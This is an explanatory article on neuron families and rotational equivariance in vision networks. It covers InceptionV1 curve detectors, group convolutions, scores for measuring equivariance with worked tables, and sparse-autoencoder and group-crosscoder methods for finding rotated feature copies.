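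High-low frequency detectors get their orientation from how they connect to two factors, which are weighted combinations of neurons in the previous layer. One factor responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. A detector takes the fine input from one side and the coarse input from the other, and Olah and colleagues show that this arrangement of weights rotates from one detector to the next.

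Suppose a detector's weight from the fine factor is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Fine texture only on the left gives 1, only on the right gives −1, and on both sides gives 0. Rotating the grid of weights by 90 degrees, with no other change, produces a detector for fine texture at the top or bottom.

With reflection, the weight grids flip instead of rotating. In the pair of neurons that detect a human beside an animal, the second neuron's weights are mirror images of the first's. Each neuron has positive weights from human detectors in the previous layer on the human's side and negative weights on the animal's side. The pattern is reversed for other neurons in the previous layer, mainly dog detectors.

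### From a family to an invariant neuron

The reverse arrangement makes a neuron b that responds equally at every orientation. Since T(b) = b, each member of the early family connects to b through the same grid of weights, rotated to match that member's orientation. When the image rotates, the activity moves to the next detector and the next position, where the weight is the same, so the weighted sum doesn't change.

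Olah and colleagues show green-purple contrast detectors combining into centre-surround detectors. A purple spot on a green background has green to the right of purple at its right edge, and green above purple at its top edge. A neuron that detects the whole spot can therefore take positive input from the "green on the right" detector at positions to the right of its centre, from the "green on top" detector at positions above its centre, and so on around the circle. They point out that this is the pattern from the high-low frequency detectors transposed, with inputs and outputs swapped.

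Different invariant neurons can use the same family. Complex Gabor neurons, which detect small line-like patterns, feed both a circle detector and a detector for lines that diverge from a point. At each position around the centre, the circle detector takes input from neurons that detect edges perpendicular to the radius, while the diverging-line detector takes input from those that detect edges parallel to it. Both sets of weights obey the rule, which determines how the weights repeat but not what their values are.

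The circle circuit also repeats at different scales. The weights that combine small curve detectors into a small circle detector resemble those that combine large curve detectors into a large one. Since the small and large versions are in different layers, T maps a neuron in one layer to a neuron in another, and the rule relates weights in separate matrices.

Later in the network, detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads combine, through mirror-image weight grids, into one that responds to either. Intervening on neurons can test whether the network depends on the separate poses. Olah reported in a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals.

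InceptionV1 sometimes creates a family and then immediately makes invariant neurons from it. For example, it combines a factor for colour in general with one for black and white to build a family of detectors with colour on one side and black and white on the other. These then combine into invariant detectors for a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

### From one family to another

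When both sides vary, the weight depends on the relationship between the two neurons. Colour centre-surround detectors are the simplest case, because changing the hue doesn't move anything in the image and the grids needn't turn. Between the neurons that Olah and colleagues selected, the same hue excites, a slightly different hue inhibits, and a very different hue has a weight near zero. For six evenly spaced hues, one row of the matrix might be

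(1, −0.3, 0, 0, 0, −0.3)

and the other rows would be shifted copies. The inhibition from similar hues makes each detector more selective. Olah and colleagues add that in early layers very different hues inhibit too, but by later layers these are already well separated.

Curve detectors have the opposite arrangement. Each early detector excites the late detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one turned by 180 degrees. Both kinds of weight lie along the curve's tangent and rotate with the detector. The worked example with weights of 1 and −0.5 is a simplified version of this circuit.

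The circuit from colour contrast detectors to line detectors involves two transformations. A line detector should fire more strongly if the colours on the two sides of the line differ, whatever they are, and less strongly if the colour changes along the line. Of the eight contrast detectors labelled A to H in the previous section, B, D, F and H detect a difference between top and bottom, while A, C, E and G detect a difference between left and right. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from the first group and negative weights from the second. A vertical line detector has the signs reversed.

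A quarter turn swaps the two sets of contrast detectors and the two line detectors, so the weights stay the same. A hue shift moves activity around within each set without changing the line detectors' sums. The circuit is therefore equivariant to rotation but invariant to hue. If we ignore the grids, two numbers determine all 16 weights.

Olah and colleagues say they chose four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easier to see. Real weights are usually less tidy. The selected examples show that a trained network can follow the rule closely, but not how closely a typical pair of families follows it.

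### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

If researchers understand a set of weights, they should be able to write a working replacement. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this with the curve detectors, whose circuit has around 50,000 weights. They first identified what the neurons in each earlier layer detect, because a weight is hard to interpret without knowing which neurons it connects. They then examined the grids of weights between families and worked out the algorithm those weights implement.

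The algorithm builds curves in stages. Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors. These then combine into the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each stage, the weights are positive where the simpler shape lies along the tangent of the shape being built. Each stage consists of rotated copies of roughly the same neuron, so an explanation of one orientation largely covers the others.

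The researchers then set the weights of a replacement network by hand, using these ideas instead of the values in InceptionV1. The network had hundreds of neurons across five layers, and according to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights. The program could be small because it only needed templates and the angles at which to rotate them.

*Curve Circuits* compared the two networks on artificial curves of many radii and orientations, and reports that the hand-made neurons approximated the natural ones across that range. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, because neurons built from a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have responded to the wrong curves.

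The replacement did worse on realistic images, where it lacked the original detectors' robustness to colour and texture. The algorithm therefore explains how the network detects clean curves, but some of the weights it leaves out probably help the original neurons cope with photographs. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of research problems, lists as open questions how well people can hand-code curve detectors and whether they can include colour.

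### Networks with the rule built in

Engineers can also impose the rule before training. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling do this with a group convolution. Besides shifting the filter, as an ordinary convolution does, it applies the other transformations in the group to it. For an input f and a filter ψ, the output at transformation g is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σₕ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

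where the sum runs over the members h of the group, and over channels if there are several. The weight depends on h and g only through g⁻¹h, which is the transformation that leads from g to h. For four rotations at one position, this is the circulant matrix again. In the first layer the input is an image, so the sum runs over pixels instead. The 2018 theorem on generalised convolutions implies that exact equivariance between layers of this kind requires weights of this form.

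The network stores one filter for each template. The software makes the rotated copies by rearranging that filter's entries, then runs an ordinary convolution with the enlarged set. All copies share one bias. With four rotations, each layer has four times as many outputs as templates, so each filter in the next layer needs four times as many weights. Cohen and Welling therefore halved the number of templates in each layer, which kept the total number of weights about the same.

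In a test on randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary seven-layer network had an error rate of 5.03%, and a version with four built-in rotations had 2.28%. A third version took the largest response over the four rotations after every layer, which made all its features invariant immediately, and had an error rate of 3.21%. Discarding orientation that early probably hurt because later layers could no longer detect how the parts of a digit were turned relative to each other. The same problem may explain why InceptionV1 keeps families of lines and curves through several layers, although it builds some invariant neurons early.

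Built-in symmetry also reduced errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which objects usually appear upright. For one architecture, building in rotations lowered the error from 9.44% to 8.84%, and building in both rotations and flips lowered it to 7.59%. Parts of an upright object, such as its edges, can still occur at many angles.

The main drawback of building symmetry into a network is the extra computation. *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (Romero, 2024) concludes that built-in symmetry makes networks use data and parameters more efficiently but requires more computation. A designer also has to choose the group in advance, whereas InceptionV1 learned rotation in some layers, hue in others and horizontal flips in later layers. Some of InceptionV1's families are also missing members, which can't happen in a group convolution because it supplies every copy.

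Several familiar families reappeared in the InceptionV1-like model with sixteen forced rotations, even though the model was untuned and had poor accuracy. Its errors could come from the forced symmetry or from bad settings, so it doesn't show whether the symmetry harms accuracy. Cohen and Welling's networks are much better evidence that it needn't, at least on small images. The absence of a familiar feature from the untuned model would also mean little, since a well-trained version might have learned it.

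The comparison covered features, not the weights between them. The model's weights repeated by design, but their values could still have differed from InceptionV1's, since two networks can build families of curve detectors from different inputs.

### One template instead of many neurons

The rule greatly reduces how much researchers have to understand. Ten early and ten late detectors with 5×5 grids have 2,500 weights between them. If the rule held exactly, ten grids, with 250 weights in total, would determine the rest. Those ten would show how early detectors at different angles affect a single late detector. Olah and colleagues compare this to reverse engineering a program in which the compiler has pasted the same function into many places, so that anyone who recognises the copies only has to understand the function once.

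Convolution has already saved researchers a lot of work in the same way. Olah and colleagues note that a biological visual system may have tens of thousands of translated copies of a feature, while a convolutional network has one filter. They hope that architectures with more built-in symmetry could simplify early vision by another factor of ten.

The saving depends on the copies being alike, and Olah and colleagues warn that one neuron may have slightly different wiring or a small exception. Suppose the 90-degree curve detector also has a weight of 0.5 from a fur detector, and the other curve detectors don't. On clean drawings of curves, where the fur detector doesn't fire, the curve detectors look like exact rotated copies. On a photograph where the fur detector fires at 0.8, the 90-degree detector's sum rises by 0.4. If the sum was −0.45 before, the ReLU still gives zero and the exception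 doesn't change the output. If it was 0.1, the activation rises to 0.5, which someone who had studied only the 0-degree detector would not predict.

Many small exceptions can together matter as much as a large one. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that the curve circuit has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Two hundred inputs with weights of 0.01 and activations of 0.5 would add 1.0 to a neuron's sum, more than the strongest input in the worked example. If these small weights don't repeat from one detector to the next, the activations could break the rule even when the large weights follow it.

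The pattern breaks more visibly when a family is missing a member. If the early family has no detector at 90 degrees, the late 90-degree detector can't take its main input from a matching neuron. It has to use neighbouring orientations or other features, so its row of weights can't be a shifted copy of the others.

Polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous. *Zoom In* gives the example of two connected neurons with five meanings each, where one weight stands for 25 connections. If each neuron's meanings include a curve at some angle, the value that suits the two curves may not suit the other 24 pairs, and the trained weight is then a compromise. The rule could therefore fail between the neurons even if it holds between the features.

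## How can one show that a set of neurons is one family?

Weights that repeat regularly suggest a family, but many small exceptions could add up and make the neurons respond differently. A more direct test is to transform the input and check whether activity moves from neuron to neuron as the definition requires. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues did this for the ten curve detectors of mixed3b, and their experiments are a good starting point for testing other candidate families.

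"Curve Detectors" makes four separate claims about ten neurons. The first is that curves themselves make the neurons fire, not something that tends to accompany curves. The second is that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve, and the third is that they respond to no other kind of stimulus. The fourth is that together they cover all orientations. Only the fourth claim is about the whole family, but it depends on the others. If one of the ten were really a clock detector, it couldn't be a rotated copy of the other neurons.

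### The curve-detector experiments

The researchers generated images that make each neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images always showed curves, even when the optimisation also rewarded variety. So the neurons are unlikely to respond about equally to curves and to something unrelated, as polysemantic neurons do. But these images don't show what makes a neuron fire weakly, and most firing is weak.

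To study weak firing, the researchers tested a single neuron, 3b:379, on photographs. They sampled a fixed number of images from each range of activation so that common weak responses wouldn't crowd out rare strong ones. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without looking at the activations, into curves at the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and opposing curves, which are more than 45 degrees off. The labels separated cleanly by activation. Curves at the preferred orientation made up most of the strongest responses, and opposing curves produced the most negative sums before the ReLU.

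The weak responses were less clear, because many images without an obvious curve made the neuron fire a little. Weak responses are so common that they dominate any simple count, so the researchers weighted each activation by its size. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found faint curves in many images that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves. They may be right, but people who expect curves will tend to find them, so 55% is the safer figure.

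Attribution rules out the possibility that 3b:379 is a clock detector, although many of the photographs that excite it most are of clocks. The method lists how much each earlier neuron contributed to the neuron's sum. When the researchers turned these contributions into pictures, the pictures showed the faint curves in the photographs.

Rotating photographs is the most direct test of whether the neurons form a family. Olah and colleagues report that when they turned photographs that excite one neuron, activity passed to the next detector. Turning a photograph doesn't change its colours, textures or objects, so this result rules out the possibility that the ten neurons respond to different kinds of object with curves at different angles. But if the 90-degree detector also responded to fur, the test could miss it, because photographs chosen to excite the 0-degree detector might contain no fur.

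The angles and radii of curves in photographs aren't known, so the researchers also drew curves and varied both. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, so the neurons don't need the context of a photograph. Colour and brightness made little difference. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and to more orientations when the curve was tighter, because a tight arc contains more directions.

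Even straight edges produced a partial response within a narrow range of angles, so the neurons might detect any shape with the right orientation. To check this, the researchers drew pairs of straight lines that meet at a corner, then rounded the corner step by step. The peak response grew with each step, as one would expect of a curve detector.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't exclude a rare second stimulus that makes one of the neurons fire. The hand labelling also covered only one of the ten neurons, and the evidence that all ten are alike comes from plots that people compared by eye. Gorton later used the same kind of plot to compare SAE features with the neurons. A numerical score would let researchers compare candidate families with each other and with chance.

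### Turning the plots into a number

Quiroga and colleagues arrange the measurements of a single neuron in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. If the neuron is invariant, the values within each row are equal. Testing a family requires such a table for every candidate member. These tables are easier to use when rearranged into one table per image, with a row for each neuron and a column for each transformation.

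The definition of a family is f(gx) = P_g f(x), so a natural score is the size of the gap between the two sides:

error = average of ‖f(gx) − P_g f(x)‖² ÷ average of ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a list, and f̄ is the average list of activations. The numerator is an average over images and every transformation except the identity. The denominator is the variance of f over the images and their transformed versions. A perfect family has an error of 0. If f(gx) and P_g f(x) were unrelated, the error would be about 2, because the variances of both lists would add up in the numerator.

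Without the division, ten neurons that almost never fire would score well whatever they detected, since the gap between two lists of zeros is zero. One could also divide each neuron's activation by its own standard deviation first. This corrects for differences in strength, which makes sense if the question is whether the neurons detect versions of the same feature. But those differences are real departures from the equation, so it's best to report the error both ways.

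Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, use another statistic that can be adapted to neurons. They start with a table M of how often pairs of words or musical chords occur near each other, relative to chance. If a symmetry holds, certain entries should be equal, so they replace each entry with the average of all the entries it should equal:

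averaged M(a, b) = (1/|G|) Σ_g M(ga, gb)

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. They then calculate how much of the original table's variance the averaged one keeps.

Storan and colleagues applied this method to 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Their table has 300 independent entries. Treating chords as equivalent when all the notes shift by the same interval leaves 26 independent numbers, which keep 83.0% of the variance. Adding inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords, leaves 19 numbers and keeps 82.2%. They also relabelled the chords at random 2,000 times, and no relabelling came close to 82.2%. To apply the method to neurons, let a be a neuron and b a rotated version of an image.

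### A table worked by hand

Suppose four candidate neurons respond to a picture of a curve at four angles as follows.

| Neuron | Image at 0° | Image at 90° | Image at 180° | Image at 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 90° | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 180° | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 270° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the neurons form a family, turning the image by 90 degrees and moving to the next neuron leaves the activation unchanged. The entries along each diagonal, with wrap-around, should therefore be equal. The main diagonal contains 1.0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.8. One step to the right, the entries 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 average 0.2. Two steps to the right they are all zero, and three steps to the right they average 0.2 again. The averaged table is circulant:

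```
0.8  0.2   0   0.2
0.2  0.8  0.2   0
 0   0.2  0.8  0.2
0.2   0   0.2  0.8
```

The mean of all 16 entries is 0.3. In the original table, the squared differences from this mean add up to 1.58. In the averaged table they add up to 4 × (0.5² + 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 1.44. Averaging therefore keeps 1.44/1.58, or 91%, of the variance.

Averaging is expected to keep 20% of the variance even in a 4 × 4 table of random numbers. To get a baseline for these particular activations, we assign the four rows to the four orientations in a different order and repeat the calculation. Shifting every label by the same number of places doesn't change the result, so only six of the 24 possible orders give different results. The correct order keeps 91% of the variance, and the other five keep between 13% and 29%.

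The error leads to the same conclusion. From the first column, the equation predicts that a quarter turn produces (0.2, 1.0, 0.1, 0). The second column is (0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0), so the squared gap is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. The average squared gap over all the turns is 0.093, and dividing it by the variance of f, 0.386, gives an error of 0.24. In the wrong orders, the error is between 1.9 and 2.4.

Both statistics depend on the same differences within the diagonals, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. The gap helps find where a family fails. Among the quarter turns, it's largest (0.21) for the turn from 270 degrees back to 0, mainly because the 270-degree neuron's response to its own orientation is 0.6, while the 0-degree neuron's response to its own is 1.0.

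A family of four has only six distinct orders, so the correct one would score best by chance one time in six, and shuffling alone can't provide strong evidence for the family. Ten evenly spaced neurons have 362,880 distinct orders. Shuffling also reveals when neurons pass the test trivially. For example, four copies of a circle detector satisfy the equation perfectly in every order, because their activations are always equal.

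A set of neurons can easily score well by accident if the same images are used to order the neurons and to calculate the score. If any four neurons with different preferred angles are sorted by the angle at which each responds most, the largest entries automatically land on the main diagonal. One can avoid this by choosing the order with one set of images and calculating the score with another. To account for the search for candidates as well, one can draw random sets of four neurons from the same layer, sort them the same way, and see how often they score as well as the candidates.

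We can also use averaging to compare symmetry groups. Adding mirror symmetry to the group would require the diagonals one and three steps to the right to be equal. In the example both average 0.2, so three numbers keep the same 91% that four did. This supports the larger group, just as the chord table supports adding inversion.

A real test needs many images, including photographs of fur, faces and text, because the equation has to hold for all of them. We calculate the gap for each image before averaging over images, because averaging each neuron's responses first could hide one neuron's extra response to fur.

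### Pixels, borders and awkward angles

Part of the error comes from rotating the images, not from the neurons. Pixels, like grids of weights, line up exactly only after turns by multiples of 90 degrees. For other angles, software has to interpolate, calculating each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones, which blurs fine detail. In a family of ten neurons spaced 36 degrees apart, only the 180-degree turn avoids interpolation.

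A useful control is to rotate an image by 36 degrees and then back. Everything returns to its original place, so any change in the activations comes from the image processing. Redrawing a curve at each angle avoids interpolation, although the line still falls differently on the pixel grid.

Borders cause another problem, because a square image turned by 45 degrees loses its corners and leaves empty triangles to fill. Filling them with black would add edges, which many early neurons detect. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) puts a circular mask over every image. The mask has an edge too, but it looks the same at every angle. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) fills the gaps with reflected parts of the image.

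The network also adds errors through aliasing. When it shrinks its feature maps, a pattern too fine for the new grid can turn into a false coarse pattern. Gruver and colleagues explain that this false pattern moves by the wrong amount when the image moves. Activation functions also cause aliasing, because they create finer detail than the grid can represent.

### Scores for whole layers

Other researchers measure the equivariance of a whole layer or network at once. Lenc and Vedaldi, in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), learn a map from a layer's response to an image to its response to the transformed image. In effect they look for a matrix M_g, possibly with an added constant, such that

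f(gx) ≈ M_g f(x)

for many images x. They report that simple linear maps are enough. This is much more informative than knowing only that some map exists. Quiroga and colleagues object that the method requires an optimisation for each layer and that the results are hard to interpret. For finding families, though, the matrix itself is worth inspecting. If a layer consisted entirely of neuron families, M_g could be a permutation matrix.

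Gruver and colleagues measure how far a network is from equivariant under very small transformations. They rotate the image by a small angle t, run the network, rotate the output back by t, and take the derivative at t = 0, which is called the Lie derivative. It's zero for an equivariant network, because rotating the output back cancels the effect of rotating the input. A classifier outputs a list of category scores, which don't need rotating back, so the derivative measures how fast the scores change as the image starts to rotate. To get the local equivariance error, they square the derivative's length, divide by the number of outputs, and average over images.

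The researchers calculated this error for 410 image classifiers. Among models of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers, whether they shifted, rotated or sheared the images, even though convolutional networks have translation symmetry built into their layers and transformers mostly don't. They also used the chain rule to divide a network's error among its layers. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from shrinking the feature maps and from activation functions, while in transformers the largest part came from cutting the image into patches.

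The comparison uses only final outputs, so it doesn't show whether transformers contain neuron families. Applying the method to a hidden layer wouldn't show this either, at least with the code in Gruver and colleagues' paper. For maps, that code rotates each channel back separately and leaves the channels in their original order. Ten perfect curve detectors would therefore have a nonzero error, because rotating the input moves some of the activity to a different channel.

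Kvinge and colleagues average the distance between f(gx) and the response that equivariance predicts, over a set of images and a finite group. One version of their measure compares the maps in a hidden layer channel by channel, and others test whether the final representation or the output probabilities are invariant. They trained ordinary networks and networks with eight built-in rotations on rotated handwritten digits, leaving out the nines because an upside-down six looks like a nine. Both kinds of network reached over 98% accuracy.

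The ordinary networks were less equivariant channel by channel, and training didn't improve this. But their final representations became more invariant, so Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the invariance arises mainly in the last layers. In a related experiment, untrained networks had the most invariant output probabilities, probably because they hardly respond to their input. For the same reason, the error for a neuron family should be divided by the variance.

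The channel-by-channel version compares each channel only with itself, so it would also miss activity that moves between channels. Kvinge and colleagues recognise this, and in an appendix they look for rotated copies among the filters of AlexNet networks trained on handwritten digits. They took one channel's slice of a filter, rotated it by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured its distance to the closest slice of any other filter. The average distance was zero in a network with built-in rotation. In the ordinary networks it stayed above zero and hardly changed during training, though it rose slightly in one that started from pretrained weights. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* calls these experiments preliminary and concludes that this kind of equivariance is unlikely to emerge.

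Requiring exact copies is too strict a standard for learned families. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are unevenly spaced and have gaps, so they would fail this test too. Averaging over randomly chosen filters could also hide a small family, and there was no shuffled baseline to show how close the nearest match would be by chance. The Circuits researchers had already reported curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet. The appendix is good evidence that most filters in these digit networks aren't exact rotated copies, but only weak evidence that the networks contain no families.

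### An equivariant layer with no family

A layer can also be perfectly equivariant without containing a family. Take the four idealised curve detectors from the first section, with activations a₁ to a₄, and suppose that the next layer has four neurons that compute running totals:

b₁ = a₁
b₂ = a₁ + a₂
b₃ = a₁ + a₂ + a₃
b₄ = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄

None of these sums is negative, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. For the curve at 0 degrees, the detectors respond with (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.2) and the totals are

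(0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 1.3).

After a quarter turn, the detectors respond with (0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0) and the totals are

(0.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.3).

No reordering turns one list of totals into the other. Yet the new totals follow exactly from the old ones through the matrix

```
0  0  -1  1
1  0  -1  1
0  1  -1  1
0  0   0  1
```

For example, the first row gives 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2. The same matrix works for every image, so a method like Lenc and Vedaldi's could fit it with no error and give the layer a perfect score. But no two of the four neurons are rotated copies of each other. The first responds to one orientation, the next two to wider ranges, and the last is invariant, so we couldn't learn how the others respond by studying one of them.

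A layer can also score poorly even though it contains a family. Mixed3b has 480 neurons, so even if its ten curve detectors were perfect, the other 470 could give the layer a poor score. Since a layer's score doesn't show whether specific neurons form a family, those neurons have to be tested themselves.

In the running-totals example, the family still exists, but its members are directions instead of neurons. Subtracting b₁ from b₂ recovers a₂, the detector for 90 degrees, and the other differences between neighbouring totals recover a₃ and a₄. The table test would fail on the four neurons, but it would succeed on those four directions if someone knew which directions to try.

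## Can families be found automatically when features are spread over many neurons?

Superposition can hide a family from tests of single neurons, as the running totals did. If a network represents some curve orientations with combinations of neurons, a search through single neurons can't find all of its curve features. An automatic method needs to find the right directions and work out which are transformed versions of each other.

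### The missing curve detectors

SAEs can find candidate directions. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained them on the network's five early layers, including mixed3b, where the ten known curve detectors leave gaps between their orientations. Most positions in a photograph, such as plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions from each photograph with probability proportional to the size of their activations. Mixed3b has several branches with different filter sizes, and its SAE covered only the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier researchers had found most of the curve detectors.

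Tests with drawn curves revealed SAE features that fill several of these gaps. Gorton plots only some of the new detectors and doesn't give a total, so it isn't clear whether they fill every gap.

The method also separated mixed features that would keep a neuron from fitting neatly into a family. One neuron in mixed3b detects boundaries but prefers those with fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Boundary detectors may therefore fit the definition of a family better as SAE features than as neurons.

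Restricting the SAE to one branch was a weakness. When Gorton later trained one on all of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. The new detectors are still valid, but the original SAE may have missed others that rely on several branches.

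An SAE also doesn't sort its features into families. Gorton could find the curve features because researchers already knew to draw curves. This approach doesn't help find a family that nobody has thought of.

### Predicting 32 images from one

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) builds the transformations into the training. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that finds the same feature in several layers or models, and a group crosscoder instead finds the same feature in transformed versions of an image. Gorton used a group G of 32 transformations, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a flip.

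Training starts with a photograph I and one position in it. The input x₀ is the list of mixed3b activations at that position:

x₀ = a(I)

The software then makes all 32 versions of the photograph, runs each through InceptionV1, and finds where the chosen position has moved to. The 32 lists of activations, joined end to end, are the target:

x = [a(gI) for every g in G]

For all 480 neurons in mixed3b, the target would have 15,360 entries, in 32 blocks of 480. A circular mask keeps the chosen positions away from the edges of the image, where rotation causes errors.

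The crosscoder has to predict the whole target from the first list alone. It calculates the strengths of its features, then uses them to rebuild the 32 blocks:

f(x₀) = ReLU(W_e x₀ + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x₀) + b_d

W_e and W_d are learned matrices, and b_e and b_d are learned constants. Column i of W_d, written dᵢ, is the dictionary vector of feature i. The training minimises

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

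The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its dictionary vector because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every dictionary vector long.

If a feature fires when the original photograph has a curve at 0 degrees, its block for a 90-degree turn must contain the activations that mixed3b produces for a curve at 90 degrees. So a single feature's dictionary vector contains a direction for every version of that feature, whether or not that version has its own neuron.

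### Matching features by shifting blocks

A second feature that fires for curves at 90 degrees should have nearly the same blocks, but starting at a different place. Gorton rotates a dictionary vector by shifting its blocks, with wrap-around, without changing the entries inside each block. The 16 rotated blocks and the 16 flipped ones shift separately.

The four idealised curve detectors from the first section show how this works. Using only quarter turns, the feature for a curve at 0 degrees has the blocks

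(0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0), (0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.9)

and the feature for a curve at 90 degrees has the same four blocks, starting with the second. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it's 0.40, so the two features look only loosely related. After one of them shifts by one block, it's 1.

Gorton scores each pair of features by the best match over the whole group:

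S_ij = max over g in G of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ)

where g dⱼ is the dictionary vector of feature j after the reordering for g. Features don't need to be exactly a multiple of 22.5 degrees apart to score well, because every angle is within 11.25 degrees of one of the 16 rotations.

The recipe for flips is more doubtful. It swaps the rotated half with the flipped half, then reverses the order of the new second half except for its first block. With four rotations, this turns

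(R₀, R₁, R₂, R₃ | F₀, F₁, F₂, F₃) into (F₀, F₁, F₂, F₃ | R₀, R₃, R₂, R₁).

Flipping an image twice restores it, but applying this recipe twice gives (R₀, R₃, R₂, R₁ | F₀, F₃, F₂, F₁), which is not the original order. If each F is the flipped version of the corresponding R, as Gorton specifies, both halves should be reversed. If the code follows the printed recipe, mirror-image pairs such as S-curves may score lower than they should. Curves and lines are less likely to be affected, because their mirror images are also rotated copies, which the shifts alone can find.

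### What the group crosscoder found

Gorton used the scores S_ij to arrange the features on a plane with UMAP, a method designed to place similar items near each other. The features formed visible clusters that largely correspond to categories the Circuits researchers had proposed by hand for mixed3b. The clusters also have some internal structure. For example, the one for divots and corners runs from angular to curved shapes.

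A similar plot for an ordinary SAE showed structure among the curve detectors but much less separation between categories. But the comparison favours the group crosscoder, because S_ij takes the best match over all rotations and flips, while the SAE plot used plain cosine similarity. Two curve detectors a quarter turn apart can have very different directions in an ordinary SAE, so a plot based on those directions won't necessarily put them together. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring rather than from better features.

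Gorton had earlier tried a method that would help separate the two explanations. For each feature of an existing SAE, it lists how strongly the feature responds to every transformed version of many images, then reorders the list to see whether it matches another feature's. This applies the definition of a family almost directly. Gorton gives no results from it and notes that the lists become very long and hard to analyse.

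The dictionary vectors also show a feature's symmetry without any test images. Gorton compared each feature's blocks with one another and displayed the similarities as a 32 × 32 grid. For a curve detector, the rotated blocks match again only after a full turn. For a line detector, two extra diagonals appear in the grid, because the blocks also match after half a turn. The grids therefore give the stabilisers from the first section automatically. They should also distinguish arcs from S-curves, because each flipped block should match a rotated one only for an arc.

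The evidence comes from one layer of one network, and most of it is visual. UMAP can distort distances, and Gorton doesn't report a numerical score for the clusters, a comparison with shuffled blocks, or a second training run. A cluster also isn't necessarily a family. The divots and corners differ in sharpness as well as orientation, so some belong to the same type without being rotated copies. A further check would be whether the best transformations are consistent with each other. If feature B matches feature A after a 45-degree turn, and C matches B after another 45, then C should match A after 90.

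### One matrix for every feature

A group crosscoder stores a separate block for every transformation of every feature, which takes a lot of memory for large groups. An equivariant SAE instead learns how the whole activation vector changes when the image is rotated, then applies that change to all the features. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) test this approach on two small networks, one fully connected and one convolutional. Both networks compress an image into 256 numbers and then rebuild it. The images contain four simple shapes, one in each quarter, and the group consists of the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees.

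If ψ(x) is the list of 256 activations and g is a quarter turn, they look for a single matrix M such that

ψ(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖ ψ(x)

for p quarter turns. This is like the matrix M_g that Lenc and Vedaldi fitted, except that powers of one matrix have to account for every rotation. On average, M explained 98.7% of the variance in the activations of the rotated images. Leaving the activations unchanged, which would work if the networks ignored rotation, explained 49% in the fully connected network and only 5% in the convolutional one.

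The SAE is trained to be invariant. The researchers choose one orientation of each image as the standard, and the SAE learns to reconstruct the activations for that orientation from the activations for any of the four. M then maps the result back to the original orientation. Each latent, or learned unit, in the SAE has a direction d. An ordinary SAE may need four latents for a shape that looks different at each quarter turn, but the equivariant SAE needs only one, because the directions for the other orientations are Md, M²d and M³d. If Md is close to d, the latent represents something that rotation doesn't change.

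Erdogan and Lucic measured how useful the SAEs were with 180 yes-or-no questions about the images.

| Question about a shape | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Is it in the image? | 8 |
| Is it there in a given orientation? | 28 |
| Is it in a given quarter of the image? | 32 |
| Is it in a given quarter and orientation? | 112 |

They trained small classifiers to answer these questions from parts of each SAE's output, comparing an equivariant SAE with 2,048 latents to ordinary SAEs with 2,048 and 8,192. Classifiers trained on the equivariant SAE's reconstructed activations did better than those trained on the output of either ordinary SAE. Classifiers trained on its latents were best at recognising whether a shape was present but worse at questions about orientation and position, as one would expect of latents trained to ignore rotation.

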